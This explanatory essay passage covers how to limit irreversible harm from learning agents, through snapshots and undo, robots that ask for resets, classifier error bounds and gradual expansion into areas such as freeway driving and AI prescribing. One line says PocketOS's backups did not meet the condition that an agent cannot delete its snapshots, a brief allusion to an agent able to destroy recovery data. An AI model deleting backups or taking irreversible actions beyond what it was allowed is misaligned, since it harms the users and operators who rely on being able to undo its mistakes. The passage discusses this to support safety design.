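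Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive mistake. If these mistakes can't be undone, it has a 37% chance of finishing without permanent damage. If snapshots can repair 99% of them, the chance rises to 99%. But if one mistake in ten affects the outside world, where snapshots don't help, the chance falls to about 90%. Better snapshots would hardly improve this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from actions that no snapshot can reverse.

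Research on undoing agents' actions has concentrated on the easier case, where the effects stay inside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for irreversible outside actions. Dropping the approval requirement for actions that a snapshot can reverse would also give people more time to read the remaining requests.

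Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake while a good snapshot still exists. If a company keeps snapshots for seven days and discovers corrupted data ten days after the mistake, the damage is permanent. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshots, a condition that PocketOS's backups did not meet.

### Robots that ask for a reset

A robot can't restore the physical world from a snapshot, but a person can sometimes put things back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise when they needed this kind of help. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table can't continue until someone returns it.

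The robot asks for a reset when a classifier predicts that it can't recover by itself. A person then resets the scene and helps label the recent states as reversible or irreversible. Once the robot is stuck, every later state is also irreversible, so the person only has to find where the change happened. They check the middle of the recording, then repeat this with whichever half contains the change. For 10,000 steps, that takes about 14 questions. The robot also learns to avoid irreversible states, because the method gives them a lower value than any other outcome.

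The robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps on difficult tasks with objects, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. At ten steps a second, that is about one every 50 minutes. This greatly reduces the need for supervision, but it doesn't prevent the first fall. Xie and colleagues point out that a robot that doesn't know the dangers in advance will inevitably enter some irreversible states while exploring. Their method therefore suits tasks where a person can undo a failure, such as by picking up a fallen object, but not tasks where the robot could injure a pedestrian.

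Their theorem also needs a very accurate classifier. If the classifier's estimate is off by at most δ in every state, the resulting policy loses at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)²

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of 0.99 and a negligible ε, the limit is 20,000δ. The robot could earn at most 100, so the limit is informative only if δ is below 0.005. A classifier with high average accuracy could easily exceed that in a few unusual states.

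More recent work suggests that changing the scene can help as much as changing the robot. Shaik and Venkataraman, for example, used a shelf below the table edge. But the shelf worked because the designers knew where objects would fall, which they wouldn't know for a robot moving through an unfamiliar house.

### Whether a narrow guarantee can grow

Restricting an agent to a small domain removes much of the reason for letting it learn during deployment. Learning is meant to prepare the agent for situations its designers didn't foresee, and the measures above work best when such situations are rare.

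Designers can start with a small domain and expand it later. In January 2024, Waymo began driving employees on freeways in Phoenix without a human driver, and in November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in three metropolitan areas. Doctronic left injectable medicines off its first list but hopes to add some once it has shown that the system is safe. Utah has also narrowed the list by removing butalbital and flecainide.

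Some steps are much larger than they look, such as going from renewing prescriptions to starting new treatments. When a system renews a prescription, a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient has already taken it, which is valuable evidence of safety. A system that starts a new treatment doesn't have this evidence. Utah recognises the difference by requiring two doctors to review each prescription during the first stage of its trials of new treatments. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, October 2026) reported that the state had approved three more trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

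Each expansion brings back the original problem in the new part of the domain, where the agent has no record. Its good results elsewhere are evidence of safety there only to the extent that the two parts are alike. SafeOpt can expand without a mentor because the engineer supplies a limit on how quickly danger can increase. Nobody has a comparable limit for the step from tablets to injections, or from city streets to freeways. The company therefore needs new supervision for the new part, though it can keep what the agent has learned about the old one.

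That makes gradual expansion less work than starting again, but the amount to check can grow quickly. Doctronic's list of 191 medicines contains 18,145 possible pairs, and each new medicine adds a pair with every medicine already on the list. Reviewing 250 prescriptions per group can't cover every pair. Pharmacists already know many of the dangerous combinations, so the company can supply these as prior knowledge. For combinations that nobody has studied, the agent must still recognise when a case is unfamiliar.

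Companies may also expand with less care as people get used to a system. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Even if a company is careful and each expansion carries only a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over ten expansions is nearly 10%. To keep the total risk below a fixed limit however often it expands the domain, the company would have to make later expansions safer than earlier ones, and it would need more evidence each time to show that it had.
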